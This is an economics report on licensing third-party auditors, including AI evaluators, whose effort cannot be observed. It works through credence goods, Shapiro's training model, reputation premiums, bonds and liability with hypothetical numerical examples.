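# Licensing of third-party auditors when their effort cannot be observed

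## What a licence can and cannot tell you about an auditor

An auditor is an outside person or organisation that examines a firm or one of its products and reports on it to other people. Accountants audit company books, verifiers check factories' emissions figures, and some organisations now test artificial intelligence systems. Governments sometimes require a licence for this work, as they do for medicine and law. Pagliero (2019), in *Occupational licensing in the EU*, reports that among workers in all occupations, 22 per cent in the European Union and between 20 and 29 per cent in the United States need a licence. Cox and Foster (1990), in *The Costs and Benefits of Occupational Regulation*, counted more than 800 occupations that at least one American state licensed.

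An audit involves three parties. The auditor examines the audited firm, which usually chooses and pays the auditor. The report user, such as a regulator, an insurer, a customer or the public, relies on the audit report without having done the work. Report users care a good deal about the auditor's diligence, meaning the effort put into the audit, but they cannot see it.

### Two reports that read the same

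Suppose a manufacturer hires an auditor to look for a dangerous fault in a new control system. One auditor spends three weeks trying unusual combinations of inputs and following up odd results. Another runs the standard tests for three days. Neither finds a dangerous fault, and both truthfully report that testing revealed none. If the fee is the same, the second auditor has saved about twelve working days. The report could state the hours worked, but its user would have only the auditor's word for them, and hours are a poor measure of attention.

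A clean result reveals little about how hard the auditor worked, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5 products in every 100 have a given fault. A diligent auditor, who tests for three weeks, finds it nine times in ten, while a careless one, who tests for three days, finds it three times in ten. The diligent auditor then passes 95.5 per cent of products (the 95 sound ones plus a tenth of the 5 faulty ones), and the careless auditor passes 98.5 per cent. A report user who initially thought the two kinds of auditor equally likely would, after one clean report, put the chance that the auditor was diligent at 49 per cent.

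The diligent auditor's clean report is nonetheless much stronger evidence that the product does not have the fault. It lowers the chance of the fault from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, while the careless auditor's clean report lowers it only to about 3.6 per cent.

Reports that identify a fault are easier to trust than clean ones, because the audited firm or a regulator can confirm the fault by reproducing it. But most reports in this example are clean.

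### Hidden competence and hidden effort

A user who distrusts a clean report may worry that the auditor did not know how to find the fault, or knew how but did not make the effort. Economists call the first problem adverse selection. Buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, so more bad ones enter the market. The second problem is moral hazard, the temptation to put in less effort when other people cannot see it and will bear the consequences.

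*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of adverse selection, and it uses the example of second-hand cars. In its simplest version, car quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see *x*, and all cars sell at one price *p*. Owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold.

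Applied to auditors, Akerlof's argument about used cars suggests that the most competent may leave for other well-paid work if the market pays everyone for average competence. Akerlof lists licensing, along with guarantees and brand names, among the institutions that counteract this problem. A licensing examination addresses it directly, because anyone who falls below the standard may not practise.

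But in Akerlof's model, owners choose only whether to sell their cars, whereas auditors choose how much effort to make, and they do so after obtaining the licence and signing the contract. An examination measures what candidates can do on a day when they have every reason to try. The economist Milton Friedman, a critic of licensing, made a related point about doctors in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), where he observed that passing an examination twenty or thirty years ago is hardly an assurance of quality now. He was thinking mostly of outdated skills, but effort can decline much faster, from one client to the next.

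Expertise does not guarantee that the expert will use it in the customer's interest. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. The experiment tested for unnecessary work, so it does not measure how many dentists would do too little. But it shows trained professionals exploiting a customer's ignorance, which no test of competence could have screened out.

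A licence can still affect effort indirectly. If the authority can withdraw it when someone detects a careless audit, an auditor with a profitable practice has a reason to be careful. Training may also make careful work easier for auditors. This idea is central to the licensing model that the economist Carl Shapiro published in 1986.

### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

With most purchases, the buyer eventually learns how good the product is. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, an experimental paper, gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Clothes are search goods, which people inspect before buying. Wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer discovers by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a category, the credence good, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using it. For example, a driver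 whose car runs again after a repair does not know whether it needed the new part.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways a seller can cheat in such a market: doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment), and billing for work never done (overcharging). A three-day audit sold as a three-week one combines undertreatment with overcharging.

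Their analysis leaves out two problems that matter for auditing. They mention in a footnote that an expert's ability and the effort put into diagnosis may be hidden, but set both aside as less specific to credence goods. They also found that every earlier model of these markets assumed one of two safeguards. Either the buyer can verify which service the seller performed, as when a mechanic hands over the old part, or the buyer can prove a bad result and hold the seller liable. They showed that with one of these safeguards, and some further conditions, posted prices can remove the seller's reason to cheat.

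Neither safeguard is dependable for an audit meant to prevent a rare disaster, because the report's user did not watch the work and the result may stay unknown for decades. To continue the invented example, suppose that one faulty product in fifty causes an accident in the year after its audit. An auditor who passes ten products a year after three days' work on each would see an accident about once in 140 years, and one who passes ten a year after three weeks on each would see an accident about once in 950 years. Over a working life, both would very probably see no accidents.

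On these numbers, an accident would shift the odds that the auditor had been careless from even to seven to one. That is real evidence but not proof, since the diligent auditor also misses one fault in ten. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, an economics paper on the same class of services, gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was sound at the last check-up. The toothache does not show that the dentist skipped anything.

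Auditing also differs from car repair in who is harmed by bad work. A driver who pays for a bad repair suffers from it, but when a firm pays for its own audit, much of the harm from a missed fault may fall on report users who had no part in the contract. The firm might therefore be content with an audit that takes three days.

### Registration, certification, licensing and accreditation

Governments and professional bodies recognise practitioners in several ways, which differ mainly in what they forbid.

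| Form | What it requires | May others practise? | What a report user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Entry on a public list, with no test of competence | No | Who the auditor is |
| Certification | Meeting a standard in order to use a title | Yes, without the title | The auditor once met the standard |
| Licensing | Meeting a minimum standard before practising | No | The auditor once met the standard and has a licence to lose |
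| Accreditation | A recognised body's formal finding that an organisation is competent to audit | Yes, unless the law makes accreditation a condition of a licence | The organisation satisfied the body when it was assessed |

An article in the policy magazine *Regulation* (2006) ranks registration as the least restrictive form of state regulation of occupations. But official names don't reliably show which form a law takes. Rottenberg (1962), in *The Economics of Occupational Licensing*, cites the Illinois Physical Therapy Registration Act, which reserved the title of registered physical therapist for people on the state's register but left everyone else free to practise physical therapy. This report calls that certification. Newer labels need the same care, including "independent verification organization", the term in California law for an officially recognised AI auditor.

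Accreditation that is formally voluntary can be compulsory in practice. Friedman wrote that almost every American state required doctors to have graduated from an approved school, and that almost every state's list of approved schools was identical to the one drawn up by a council of the American Medical Association, the doctors' own association. The association's view of a school therefore determined whether its graduates could become doctors.

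Under any form of recognition, an authority can regulate an auditor's inputs, conduct or results. Rules on inputs cover training and, for an organisation, staff, tools and secure facilities. Rules on conduct cover how the auditor works. For instance, they may require a minimum number of days on site or records of every test, or bar other business with the audited firm. Rules on results cover whether the audit was right. The authority might have a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests, or make the first one pay for faults it missed.

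Cox and Foster describe licensing as working through requirements on inputs, such as education, and limits on conduct, such as advertising. They discuss monitoring the quality of outputs separately. Inputs are the easiest of the three to check, because a regulator can confirm that a diploma or laboratory exists, but they show the least about effort on a particular job. A rule requiring three weeks on site can ensure that auditors attend, but not that they work diligently. Results would be the best guide to diligence, but they are the scarcest evidence in audits for rare disasters.

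### Protection of quality or protection of incumbents

Economists have argued about licensing for decades, mostly without auditors in mind. Pagliero describes two opposing traditions.

The first grows out of Akerlof's paper and treats licensing as a remedy for buyers' ignorance. In 1979, Leland showed that the decline in quality Akerlof had suggested occurs generally in markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard benefits society in a number of cases, though it is generally not the ideal solution. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Metzger, in a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the lemons problem is general but concluded that it cannot by itself justify licensing, because a minimum standard may or may not be socially desirable.

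The other tradition looks at who asks for licences. Rottenberg noted that requests for new or stricter licensing laws almost always came from practitioners and hardly ever from their customers. He explained this by the exemption that such laws usually gave to people already in the trade. A new entry requirement raises costs for newcomers, so fewer of them enter and prices rise. Exempt practitioners collect the higher price without having paid the new cost, which gives each cohort a reason to make entry harder for the next. In Illinois, a 1909 law required new barbers to attend barber school or serve an apprenticeship, and to pass an examination. By 1951 the state had added age and citizenship rules, required both school and apprenticeship, lengthened the course to nine months and demanded ten years of general schooling before it began.

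Stigler (1971) generalised the point in *The theory of economic regulation*, arguing that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit and that any occupation with enough political power will seek to control entry. An article in ProMarket calls his evidence crude, noting that it rests on two brief case studies, one of trucking rules and one of state licensing laws.

Friedman wanted to abolish licences even for doctors. He argued that certification gives the public the same information without barring anyone from practising, and that people who knowingly choose an uncertified practitioner are responsible for that choice. His argument is strong when the person choosing bears the consequences, but much weaker for audits, because the audited firm could choose a cheap uncertified auditor and leave the public with the risk. That is a reason to restrict the firm's choice, but it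 does not show that auditors who pass the test will work any harder.

Both traditions are mainly about who gets into a profession, and the three-day auditor may already be in it. They leave open whether licensing makes auditors more diligent at all, and if so, how. If the threat of losing a licence is too weak a deterrent, auditors may also have to face liability or post a bond, which is money they pledge in advance and forfeit if someone proves their work was careless. Or licensing may do little except restrict entry, in which case report users pay more for the same three days of testing.

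## Shapiro's model of licensing as required training

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a licence as a rule about inputs that requires a minimum amount of training to practise. The regulator still cannot see how well anyone works, but trained people find it easier to do good work, so they have less to gain by skimping.

Shapiro's model covers professions whose clients cannot judge a service before they buy it. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, explains it using the example of doctors. The client in the model both pays for the service and benefits from it, whereas in auditing the audited firm usually pays and the report user benefits. The simplest starting point is a single client who wants good work and the price that client has to pay to get it.

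### Why good work has to sell above cost

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced promises about quality. They assumed that buyers know who each seller is and talk to one another at no cost, so if a seller cheats one buyer, all of them know by the next period. Buyers then stop buying from that seller any product whose quality they cannot check beforehand, and the seller cannot return to the trade under a new name.

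Ordinary competition fails even in this favourable setting, because it pushes the price of a good product down to its production cost. At that price, honest sellers earn no more than they could elsewhere, so they lose nothing if buyers desert them. They can also make a quick profit by selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality they can verify, so nobody supplies anything better.

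Klein and Leffler concluded that the price has to be above the competitive level. A seller who cheats then loses the extra profit from future sales, so sellers keep their promises if that profit is worth more than the one-time gain from breaking them. Klein and Leffler found an early form of the idea in Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many workers of equal or greater skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

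Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, reached a similarly qualified view of reputation: it works imperfectly, because it rewards good work only after a delay. He had also worked out how large the price premium must be, in a working paper, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Write *s* for quality, *c*(*s*) for the cost of providing it and *s*₀ for the lowest legal quality. A seller known for quality *s* who keeps it up earns *p*(*s*) − *c*(*s*) in every period. At an interest rate of *r* per period, this income is worth (1 + *r*)/*r* times that amount today. A seller who cuts quality to the legal minimum, sells once on the old reputation and leaves the trade earns *p*(*s*) − *c*(*s*₀). Staying honest is at least as profitable if the price is no lower than

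*p*(*s*) = *c*(*s*) + *r*[*c*(*s*) − *c*(*s*₀)].

Free entry stops the price from going any higher. New sellers have no reputation, so they must start by charging the price of the lowest quality and lose money on their first good piece of work. If later prices more than made up for that loss, more sellers would enter. Established sellers therefore look very profitable, but over a career they only recover what they spent on building a reputation. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro 1983), the premium both deters sellers from cutting quality and repays their investment in reputation.

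Buyers get the quality they expect, and they pay the premium because they know sellers would cut quality without it. A stricter legal minimum can still help buyers, because sellers then save less by cheating, which reduces the premium. As Shapiro pointed out in the 1980 paper, a stricter minimum also reduces the value of every good reputation. In this model, the most respected practitioners would therefore lose money from a stricter rule, which is hard to reconcile with Rottenberg and Stigler's suspicion that practitioners want stricter rules to enrich themselves.

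### What training adds

In his 1980 paper, Shapiro noted that training can make good service cheaper for a skilled worker to provide, just as expensive machinery can for a garage, but he set training aside to study reputation alone. His 1986 model includes training.

In Shapiro's model, professionals choose how much to train and what quality of service to provide. Clients cannot see quality in advance, and in the case most favourable to licensing they cannot see training either, so they have to rely on reputation. Past results reveal quality imperfectly but, as Svorny explains, a good reputation still has some market value. According to Klee's *How Do Professional Licensing Regulations Affect Practitioners?* (2013), the regulator can observe training but not quality, and therefore sets a minimum for training.

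Klee describes training and quality in the model as strategic complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. Good service takes a poorly trained professional much more effort than bad service. Training narrows this difference, so a training requirement improves quality indirectly.

Professionals may train too little if nobody requires them to train. Svorny stresses that it would be costly for them to show clients how much training they have, and clients won't pay extra for training they cannot see. Each professional then trains only as far as it reduces his or her own costs.

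Clients also differ in how much they care about quality. In the 1980 paper, Shapiro gave each client a basic value for having the service at all and a separate taste for quality, so some would rather buy a cheap, poor service than pay for a good one.

In Shapiro's 1986 model, compulsory training may raise total surplus (the value clients get from the service minus the cost of providing it) if clients cannot see how much training each professional has. If they can see it, the rule makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Licensing tends to benefit clients who value quality highly at the expense of those who do not. Certification tends to do the same and can also lead professionals to train too much in order to impress clients. A model simple enough to work by hand reproduces the reasoning behind each of these conclusions.

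### A simplified version with numbers

This version of the model is this report's own, not Shapiro's. An auditor does one audit a year at a price *p*. A diligent audit costs the auditor *c*_H and a careless one *c*_L, so carelessness saves Δ*c* = *c*_H − *c*_L. Someone discovers a careless audit with probability *q*, and the auditor then loses the licence or the reputation and never works as an auditor again. The auditor cares only about money, as sellers do in Klein and Leffler's model. An auditor with some professional pride would need less incentive to be diligent.

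Let *V* be the value, a year from now, of all the profits the auditor can still expect from diligent work. A sum due in a year is worth δ = 1/(1 + *r*) times as much today. A careless audit therefore saves Δ*c* now and costs δ*qV* on average. Diligence pays if

δ*qV* ≥ Δ*c*.

A diligent auditor makes a profit of *p* − *c*_H every year. At an interest rate of *r*, such an income starting next year is worth (*p* − *c*_H)/*r* today, and that amount is the same thing as δ*V*. Putting it into the condition and solving for the price gives

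*p* ≥ *c*_H + *r*Δ*c*/*q*.

This is close to a formula in the 1980 paper. Shapiro considered the case where buyers sometimes fail to discover the true quality even after the purchase, and gave safety features as an example. The premium then grows in proportion to *r* divided by the chance of discovery, which corresponds to *q* here.

Suppose a diligent audit costs $1.0m, a careless one costs $0.3m, the interest rate is 10 per cent and *q* is 0.2. Carelessness saves $0.7m, so the premium must be 0.1 × 0.7/0.2 = $0.35m, and clients have to pay at least $1.35m for a diligent audit. At that price the auditor's future profits are worth $3.5m today. A one-in-five chance of losing them costs $0.7m on average, which equals the saving from carelessness.

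The table compares this case with others. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Diligent audit costs | Careless audit costs | Effort saving (Δ*c*) | Detection probability (*q*) | Lowest price at which diligence pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.35 |
| Training helps only diligent work | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Training helps both equally | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
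| Training helps only careless work | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| No training, detection rare | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 4.50 |
| Training helps only diligent work, detection rare | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.30 |

Training might, for example, teach auditors to recognise the unusual patterns that point to a hidden fault. This would shorten a thorough search but would not help an auditor who runs only the standard tests. If it reduces the cost of a diligent audit to $0.8m, the price can fall by $0.30m. Of this, $0.20m comes from the lower cost of the work and $0.10m from a smaller premium, because auditors now save less by being careless and so need less extra pay to stay diligent. Clients would gain from such training as long as it added less than $0.30m to the price of each audit.

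If software that speeds up the standard tests takes $0.2m off the cost of both kinds of audit, clients benefit from the lower cost, but auditors still save $0.7m by cutting effort and are as tempted to do so as before. Training that taught only shortcuts would raise the price of a diligent audit to $1.45m, even though a diligent auditor never uses them, because clients would have to pay more to keep auditors diligent. A regulator who counts hours of instruction cannot tell which of these effects the training has.

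### Who gains from compulsory training

To see when a licensing law is worth having, suppose the training that helps only diligent work costs $0.1m per audit, for refresher courses and equipment, so that a diligent audit now costs $0.9m in all. Some clients want a diligent audit, while others are content with a careless one and pay its cost of $0.3m.

If clients cannot see who has trained, an auditor who plans to be careless will also skip the training. Carelessness then saves the auditor $0.6m instead of $0.5m, and clients have to pay $1.20m to be sure of diligence. An enforced law that requires all auditors to train removes this extra saving and lowers the price of a diligent audit to $1.15m. But it also raises the price of a careless audit to $0.4m, because careless auditors must now pay for training that does not help with careless work.

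A client who values a diligent audit at $1.18m and has no use for a careless one buys nothing without the law. With the law, this client buys a diligent audit that costs $0.9m to provide, and society gains $0.28m. For each client who wants a careless audit, society spends $0.1m on useless training. The gain from one new client therefore outweighs the waste on two clients who want careless audits, but not three. The clients who would have bought diligent audits anyway save $0.05m each, but that money comes out of the auditors' profits and leaves total surplus unchanged. This is why Shapiro concluded only that licensing *may* raise total surplus, and why licensing favours the clients who care most about quality.

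His result for visible training also follows directly. If clients can see who has trained, those who want diligence hire only trained auditors. An auditor who stops training loses these clients at once, so the price of a diligent audit is $1.15m even without the law. Clients who want a careless audit still pay $0.3m. The law would not benefit the first group and would cost the second $0.1m per audit.

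Prices are a poor guide to which of these cases applies, because average fees can rise after a licensing law whether the public gains or the law only keeps competitors out. Klee reports that in Shapiro's model licensing increases both quality and prices on average. In the numerical example, the law makes diligent audits cheaper, but the average fee can still rise because careless audits become more expensive and some clients start buying diligent audits, which cost more than careless ones.

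### Certification instead of a licence

If a licence is unnecessary when clients can see how much training each professional has, the government could give them that information instead. Shapiro calls this kind of policy "certification". It gives clients more information than a title that professionals either have or lack. In the example, it would reduce the price of a diligent audit to $1.15m, as a licence does, while leaving the price of a careless audit at $0.3m.

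Some economists have read the model as an argument for certification. Svorny writes that Shapiro explicitly said certification would produce the same results and did not argue for licensing over it. Klee reports that in his 2010 extension of the model, certification never does worse than licensing, and can do better only where the licensing rule forces people to train more than they otherwise would.

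But the abstract of the 1986 paper is less favourable to certification than either account. Shapiro warns there that certification may cause excessive training as a signal, and may then be worse than licensing or no policy at all. The signal can be wasteful if, in the example, training costs $0.25m per audit instead of $0.1m. Training still saves only $0.2m of work, so a diligent audit costs $1.05m in all with a trained auditor and $1.0m with an untrained one, and the training wastes money. But clients who can see the training need to pay a trained auditor only $1.30m to be sure of diligence, against $1.35m for an untrained one. They therefore choose the trained auditor, and others have to train to keep their business.

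Clients seem to save $0.05m on each audit. That saving can disappear if new auditors have to win their first clients by working below cost, as sellers do in the 1980 paper, because auditors who expect smaller profits later cannot afford such large discounts at the start. Over auditors' whole careers, clients then pay the extra cost of the training, and nobody gains.

Auditors are most likely to over-train if clients can see every additional course they take. A certificate that shows only whether an auditor has met one moderate standard makes over-training less likely, because clients would not see any further training. This may explain part of the disagreement about certification, though the example alone cannot settle it.

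Friedman's case for certification is weak where a poor choice of practitioner harms other people, and such harm is a traditional reason to prefer a licence. Svorny gives the example of an untrained doctor's patient passing on an infectious disease. But she warns that if licensing makes doctors too expensive, people may treat themselves and spread the disease further.

### Keeping fees high by limiting entry

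Training reduces the gain from carelessness, but a licence could instead deter carelessness by giving its holder more to lose. Svorny has argued since 1987 that licensing works because it keeps competitors out and so makes a practice profitable. A doctor who loses the licence loses those profits as well as the return on years of training. She compares this to an employer who pays more than the going wage so that workers fear dismissal. In her view, certification cannot have the same effect because uncertified competitors would eliminate the profits.

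Low pay early in a career can strengthen the threat of losing a licence. Svorny mentions that would-be certified public accountants in California had to work long hours at very low pay for two years before they could get a licence. Afterwards they earned more than they could elsewhere, so an accountant who lost the licence would forfeit the reward for those two years.

Her argument counts high profits and limits on competition, the usual complaints about licensing, as possible benefits to clients. The numerical example suggests a limit to this defence. Suppose there is no useful training, the law requires clients to buy audits, and restricted entry raises the price from $1.0m to $1.2m. A diligent auditor's profits, counting this year's, are worth $2.2m. An auditor who is careless every year until someone finds out can expect $3.3m, so carelessness is still more profitable, and clients pay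 a fifth more for audits that are no better. The two strategies are worth the same, $3.85m, only when the price reaches $1.35m. If restricted entry raises the price by less than this, it only transfers money from clients to auditors.

The two arguments also lead to different policies. Shapiro's implies that a regulator should choose training that makes diligence easier and license everyone who completes it. Svorny's implies that the content of training is secondary, and that a costly entry requirement can be useful even if it teaches nothing. Klee cites a 2012 model by Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordoñez that goes further, in which the regulator simply taxes entry. The tax keeps out people who do not expect to build a good enough reputation to recover what they paid.

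Later economists have combined several of these effects in one model. Patino Pena models a licence as a fee plus a training requirement, in a market where buyers know less than sellers and workers choose their occupation. In Kleiner and Soltas's (2022) model, licensing restricts the supply of workers but also affects demand for them through their quality. Neither model assumes that an entry requirement improves the work.

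### What the result depends on

Compulsory training can make auditors diligent only if it makes diligent work cheaper relative to careless work and the law causes people to train more than they otherwise would. Klee tested the second condition by comparing American states' rules for four occupations over time. Stricter rules were not associated with more people taking vocational classes and, if anything, were associated with fewer. Some kinds of rule were associated with more training since people had started their current job. These measures miss courses that people finished before they entered the occupation, which is when many licences require them, so the mixed findings are weak evidence against the model. They do show that a regulator cannot assume a stricter rule produces more training.

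Careless work must also be detected. If the detection probability *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the lowest price at which an untrained auditor will be diligent rises from $1.35m to $4.5m. Training reduces that price only to $3.3m, still about four times what the audit costs. Doubling *q* from 0.02 to 0.04 would reduce it more, to $2.75m without training. When detection is already likely, training can help more than better detection. Doubling *q* from 0.2 to 0.4 saves clients $0.175m per audit, while training saves them $0.30m before they pay for it. Rare disasters belong at the low end of this range. The careless auditor in the earlier example, who sees an accident about once in 140 years, faces a yearly detection probability of about 0.007 even if every accident leads to loss of the licence.

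Delay has a similar effect to a low chance of detection. Shapiro also considered the case where buyers are certain to learn the true quality, but only after several periods. Under his formula, with a ten-year delay and an interest rate of 10 per cent, the $1.0m audit would be priced at about $2.12m. The price is this high because an auditor who did poor work would collect ten years of savings before losing any clients.

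Careless auditors might use the time they save to take on more clients. Klein and Leffler allowed for this and found that a high enough price can still keep sellers honest, provided that cheats cannot expand too much. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a cheat's extra output must be less than 20 times the seller's normal output. But their model assumes that cheating is certain to be detected by the next period. With *q* at 0.2 and interest at 10 per cent, the limit is only twice the normal output, unless taking on more careless work also makes detection more likely.

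An auditor who spends three days on an audit instead of three weeks could do five in the same time. If each of the five had an independent one-in-five chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one was exposed would be about 67 per cent. Even so, clients would have to pay about $2.29m per audit to make diligence worthwhile for the auditor, compared with $1.35m when the auditor can do only one. Capping the number of audits each auditor may sign would remove that difference, and a cap is easier to enforce than a rule about effort.

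Finally, the premium depends on clients being willing to pay for quality and refusing offers that are too cheap to be credible. A client who wants a diligent audit and knows what one costs should turn down an auditor who asks for $0.9m, because only careless work is profitable at that price. A client who wants only the document would accept, and is likely to do so when the law demands an audit and someone else bears the harm from a missed fault. If enough clients are like that, the auditor who works for three weeks loses business to the one who works for three days, even if both have been trained.

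## Whether auditors must also post a bond or face liability

A licence is worth keeping only if the auditor expects to make a profit, and clients who want only the document have no reason to pay more than the audit costs. A bond that the auditor forfeits if someone proves an audit was careless gives the auditor something to lose even when the fee barely covers the cost of the work.

### Adding a bond to the condition

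In the simple model, a careless auditor saves Δ*c* today and, with probability *q*, loses future profits worth *V* a year from now. If the auditor loses a bond of size *B* at the same time, diligence pays when

δ*q*(*V* + *B*) ≥ Δ*c*.

Each extra dollar of future profits reduces the bond an auditor needs by a dollar. With an effort saving of $0.7m, an interest rate of 10 per cent and a detection probability of 0.2, future profits and the bond must total at least $3.85m. An auditor with no future profits needs a bond for the whole amount. If the fee is $1.2m and a diligent audit costs $1.0m, future profits are worth $2.2m and a bond of $1.65m makes up the difference.

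A compulsory bond of $3.85m also makes it unprofitable to offer careless audits at a suspiciously low price. An auditor who charges $0.9m for careless work that costs $0.3m makes $0.6m at once, but can expect to lose $0.7m of the bond in present value. The bond therefore protects report users even when the client does not care about quality.

The cost of a bond depends on who receives the interest. If the auditor receives it, pledging the money costs nothing and clients can buy a diligent audit for $1.0m. If the holder of the bond keeps it, $3.85m returned after a year is worth only $3.5m today, so the auditor must charge an extra $0.35m, the same premium as without a bond.

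A single bond gives less protection when an auditor has several audits open, because the auditor can lose it only once. An auditor who does five audits carelessly saves $3.5m and has a 67 per cent chance of being exposed, so a single bond would have to be about $5.73m to deter the carelessness.

The detection probability *q* multiplies both the auditor's future profits and its bond, so a lower *q* requires a larger bond. If *q* falls to 0.02, an auditor without future profits needs a bond of $38.5m. It needs $110m if *q* is 0.007, the yearly chance that an accident exposes the careless auditor described earlier. If nobody ever detects careless work, no bond is large enough.

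### Why large bonds are rare

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applied similar reasoning to people who enforce the law. In the summary in *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017), an enforcer, such as a police officer or an auditor, can take a bribe *b*. The state detects the bribe with probability *p*, in which case the enforcer has to take another job at the ordinary wage. To keep enforcers honest, the state must pay them *b*(1 − *p*)/*p* more than that wage.

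If an enforcer is offered a $0.7m bribe and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, it takes $2.8m in extra pay to deter them from accepting. Deterring an auditor who would save the same amount by skipping work takes $3.5m before interest, because the auditor keeps that saving even if caught, while an enforcer who is caught doesn't get the bribe.

Becker and Stigler proposed charging enforcers an entry fee equal to their extra pay, so that they earn no more over time than they could elsewhere. The fee works as a bond. An enormous fee would seem to let the state inspect very rarely, but Olken notes that a high fee would also tempt the state to dismiss enforcers without cause, which is a reason to keep the fee moderate and inspect more often.

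Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, derived much the same condition for employees. In their basic model, an employer should spend nothing on monitoring and ask for a large bond. But real employers do monitor, and they rarely ask for explicit bonds. In 1983, about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors.

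Workers' lack of cash is a poor explanation for why employers don't require bonds, because employers don't ask for even the sums that new workers could afford. Another possibility is that an employer who holds a bond will invent misconduct to keep it. Giving forfeited money to charity would not solve this, since the employer could still threaten forfeiture to make people work harder or for less. Courts in the United States and England also refuse to enforce contractual penalties larger than the loss from the breach, although American employers have traditionally been free to dismiss workers at will. Dickens and colleagues suspected that the main obstacle was a sense of fairness. Managers hesitate to impose disproportionate punishments, and threats aimed at a few dishonest workers can antagonise the rest.

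An audited firm that held its own auditor's bond could threaten to claim it unless the report was favourable, so an independent body should hold the money and decide whether the auditor forfeits it. A statute could set the amount and so avoid the rule against contractual penalties. But an auditor with $3.85m at stake has a strong reason to contest forfeiture in court, and a tribunal may hesitate to take so much for one skipped test. If either makes forfeiture less likely, *q* falls and the bond has to be even larger.

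### An evaluator with $5m and a disaster costing $1bn

Liability for harm can give an auditor the same incentive as a bond, but only up to the amount the auditor can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose at most $30,000 in a lawsuit, so the other $70,000 has no effect on their behaviour. In Shavell's model, the socially optimal level of care *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*, where *x* is also the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *ℓ* is the harm. An injurer with assets *y* smaller than *ℓ* instead minimises roughly *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

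Suppose a small evaluator with $5m in assets tests a system that could do $1bn of damage. As in the earlier example, 5 per cent of systems are faulty, and a diligent audit misses 10 per cent of faults while a careless one misses 70 per cent. Suppose one in ten faulty systems that pass causes the disaster within a year. The chance of disaster is 0.35 per cent after a careless audit and 0.05 per cent after a diligent one. Diligence costs $0.7m and prevents $3m of expected damage, so it is worthwhile.

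Liability alone would not make diligence worthwhile for the evaluator. If the law makes auditors pay whenever a system they cleared causes harm, carelessness raises the evaluator's expected payment from $2,500 to $17,500. That $15,000 increase is far less than the $700,000 it would spend on diligence. Allowing for a year's interest, the evaluator would need about $257m in assets for the liability to outweigh that cost.

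In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the risk that a defendant escapes detection from the risk that it cannot pay, which earlier writers had treated as one problem. Both risks apply to the evaluator in this example, because the disaster that would expose careless work is rare and the evaluator's $5m would cover half a per cent of the damage.

The same $5m is a powerful deterrent if the evaluator can lose it even when no disaster occurs. A $5m bond that the evaluator forfeits if proven careless is large enough to deter carelessness whenever the probability of detection is at least 15.4 per cent.

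### When a licence is enough and when a bond is needed

Let *A* be the most that an auditor can pledge. The licence alone is enough to make the auditor diligent if δ*qV* ≥ Δ*c*. If δ*qV* < Δ*c* ≤ δ*q*(*V* + *A*), the auditor will be diligent only with a bond of at least Δ*c*/(δ*q*) − *V*. If δ*q*(*V* + *A*) < Δ*c*, no bond the auditor can afford will make diligence worthwhile.

The table applies these conditions to the $5m evaluator. The effort saving is $0.7m and the interest rate 10 per cent.

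| Fee for an audit that costs $1.0m | Licence alone is enough | Bond also needed | Neither is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0m (no future profits) | Never | *q* of 15.4% or more | *q* below 15.4% |
| $1.2m (future profits worth $2.2m) | *q* of 35% or more | *q* from 10.7% to 35% | *q* below 10.7% |
| $1.35m (future profits worth $3.85m) | *q* of 20% or more | *q* from 8.7% to 20% | *q* below 8.7% |

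In the last column, a regulator has to change something other than the size of the bond, most obviously by improving detection or by training auditors so that diligent work is easier. Shavell discusses other remedies for injurers who cannot pay. Criminal penalties can deter people with little money, although they are costly to impose. Safety rules can require particular precautions, within the limits of what the regulator knows. The law can also extend liability to a wealthier party that can control the injurer, as when firms are liable for harm their employees cause. This last remedy is awkward for auditors because the wealthy party is often the audited firm, and a firm that controls its auditor defeats the purpose of the audit.

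### Bond, negligence, strict liability and insurance

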